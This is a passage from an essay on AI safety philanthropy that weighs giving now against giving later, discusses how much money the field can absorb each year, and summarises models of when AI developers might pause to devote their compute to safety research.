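MacAskill and Davidson accept that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Jeff Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) shows why. Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and Kaufman has $200,000 to give. If he has already decided to give half of it now, giving the other $100,000 now would raise this year's funding by 9%, while giving it next year would raise that year's funding by only 1%.

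*Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* recommends spending. Its author once suggested saving money to donate later, but now expects new donors to fill many of the best openings soon. Money from donors who already have cash is relatively scarce until more of Anthropic's shares come out of lock-up.

Some opportunities also have deadlines. Campaigns for the 2028 American elections will take shape in 2027, and money that arrives after the vote can't affect who governs for the next few years. Carol N puts spending on the 2026 elections alone at $20 billion, so politics could absorb far more money than AI safety charities can, though that money couldn't come from charitable funds. But some political work takes a long time to produce results.

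Early grants can also create projects for later donors to expand, so a small grant in 2026 could determine what large funders can support in 2028. Funders learn from early grants too, if they check the results.

MacAskill agrees that the best spending now often lets donors give more, and more effectively, later. He thinks such opportunities may amount to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carol N thinks most ordinary grants have this effect, because they give organisations time to work out what to do and to earn trust. Much of the gap between 5% and 30–50% therefore depends on how many of today's grants build something that larger donors can use.

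A more general argument for speed is that preparing too little for AGI would be worse than preparing too much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that, taken to extremes, this reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending. The argument supports a larger budget, but it doesn't show whether the next million dollars would achieve anything.

### How fast the field can absorb money

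The older models are weakest on this point. Cook and Corlouer assume that returns to spending diminish in the same way every year, although they acknowledge that funders have too few people to vet projects and too few good projects that can grow. They expect returns to improve as grantmakers help start new groups. Some of their readers also doubted that extra spending always helps, since beyond some point it might do harm, for example by giving the field a reputation for waste.

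Cook and Corlouer's second model comes closer to the problem because the funder has a stock of "capacity" instead of money, which includes people, skills and trust. The funder can invest in capacity to make it grow, or use some of it up on urgent work. With a 2030 median, the best plan uses 5–10% of capacity a year on urgent work and invests the rest. Training researchers would count as investment here, so a funder can spend money quickly and still be preparing for later.

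Suppose the field can use $2 billion well in 2027, and that donors can increase this amount by at most 50% a year by paying for new groups and training.

| Usable money, $ billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors pay for growth from 2027 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Donors pay for growth from 2029 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Donors who wait could have far more money in 2030 but would be able to spend less than half as much of it well. Growth of 50% is also optimistic, since it is more than twice the recent growth rate of the field's technical staff.

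Two formal models from October 2026 cover the timing of safety work in more detail, but they concern AI companies' computing power, not grants. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a developer with a 12-month lead over its rivals can pause and move its research computing to safety. If it pauses later, it has stronger AI to help with the research, and the results have less time to go out of date. If stronger AI made research 50% more productive and 20% more of the results stayed useful, a later pause would yield 1.8 times as much lasting knowledge, though that knowledge couldn't protect anyone during the earlier period.

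In the main scenario, pausing once AI can automate coding cuts the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, to 15%, and starting the pause later does not lower it further. Waiting for better research tools is therefore not always worthwhile, even when they make research more productive.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines who should pay for safety computing and when. At its baseline budget, choosing the timing well and having customers pay achieves nearly all the gain from the more complicated rules it tests.

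Computing power can switch to safety work far faster than a charity can expand. The comparison of early and late pauses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also leaves out learning that depends on time passing, which may be the most important limit for philanthropy. MacAskill worries that his case for waiting would fail if giving well depends on real-world lessons that must be learned in sequence. AI workers could read a thousand grant proposals in an afternoon, but they couldn't find out that quickly whether a new organisation keeps its staff, or whether a crop survives a season in simulated nuclear-winter conditions.
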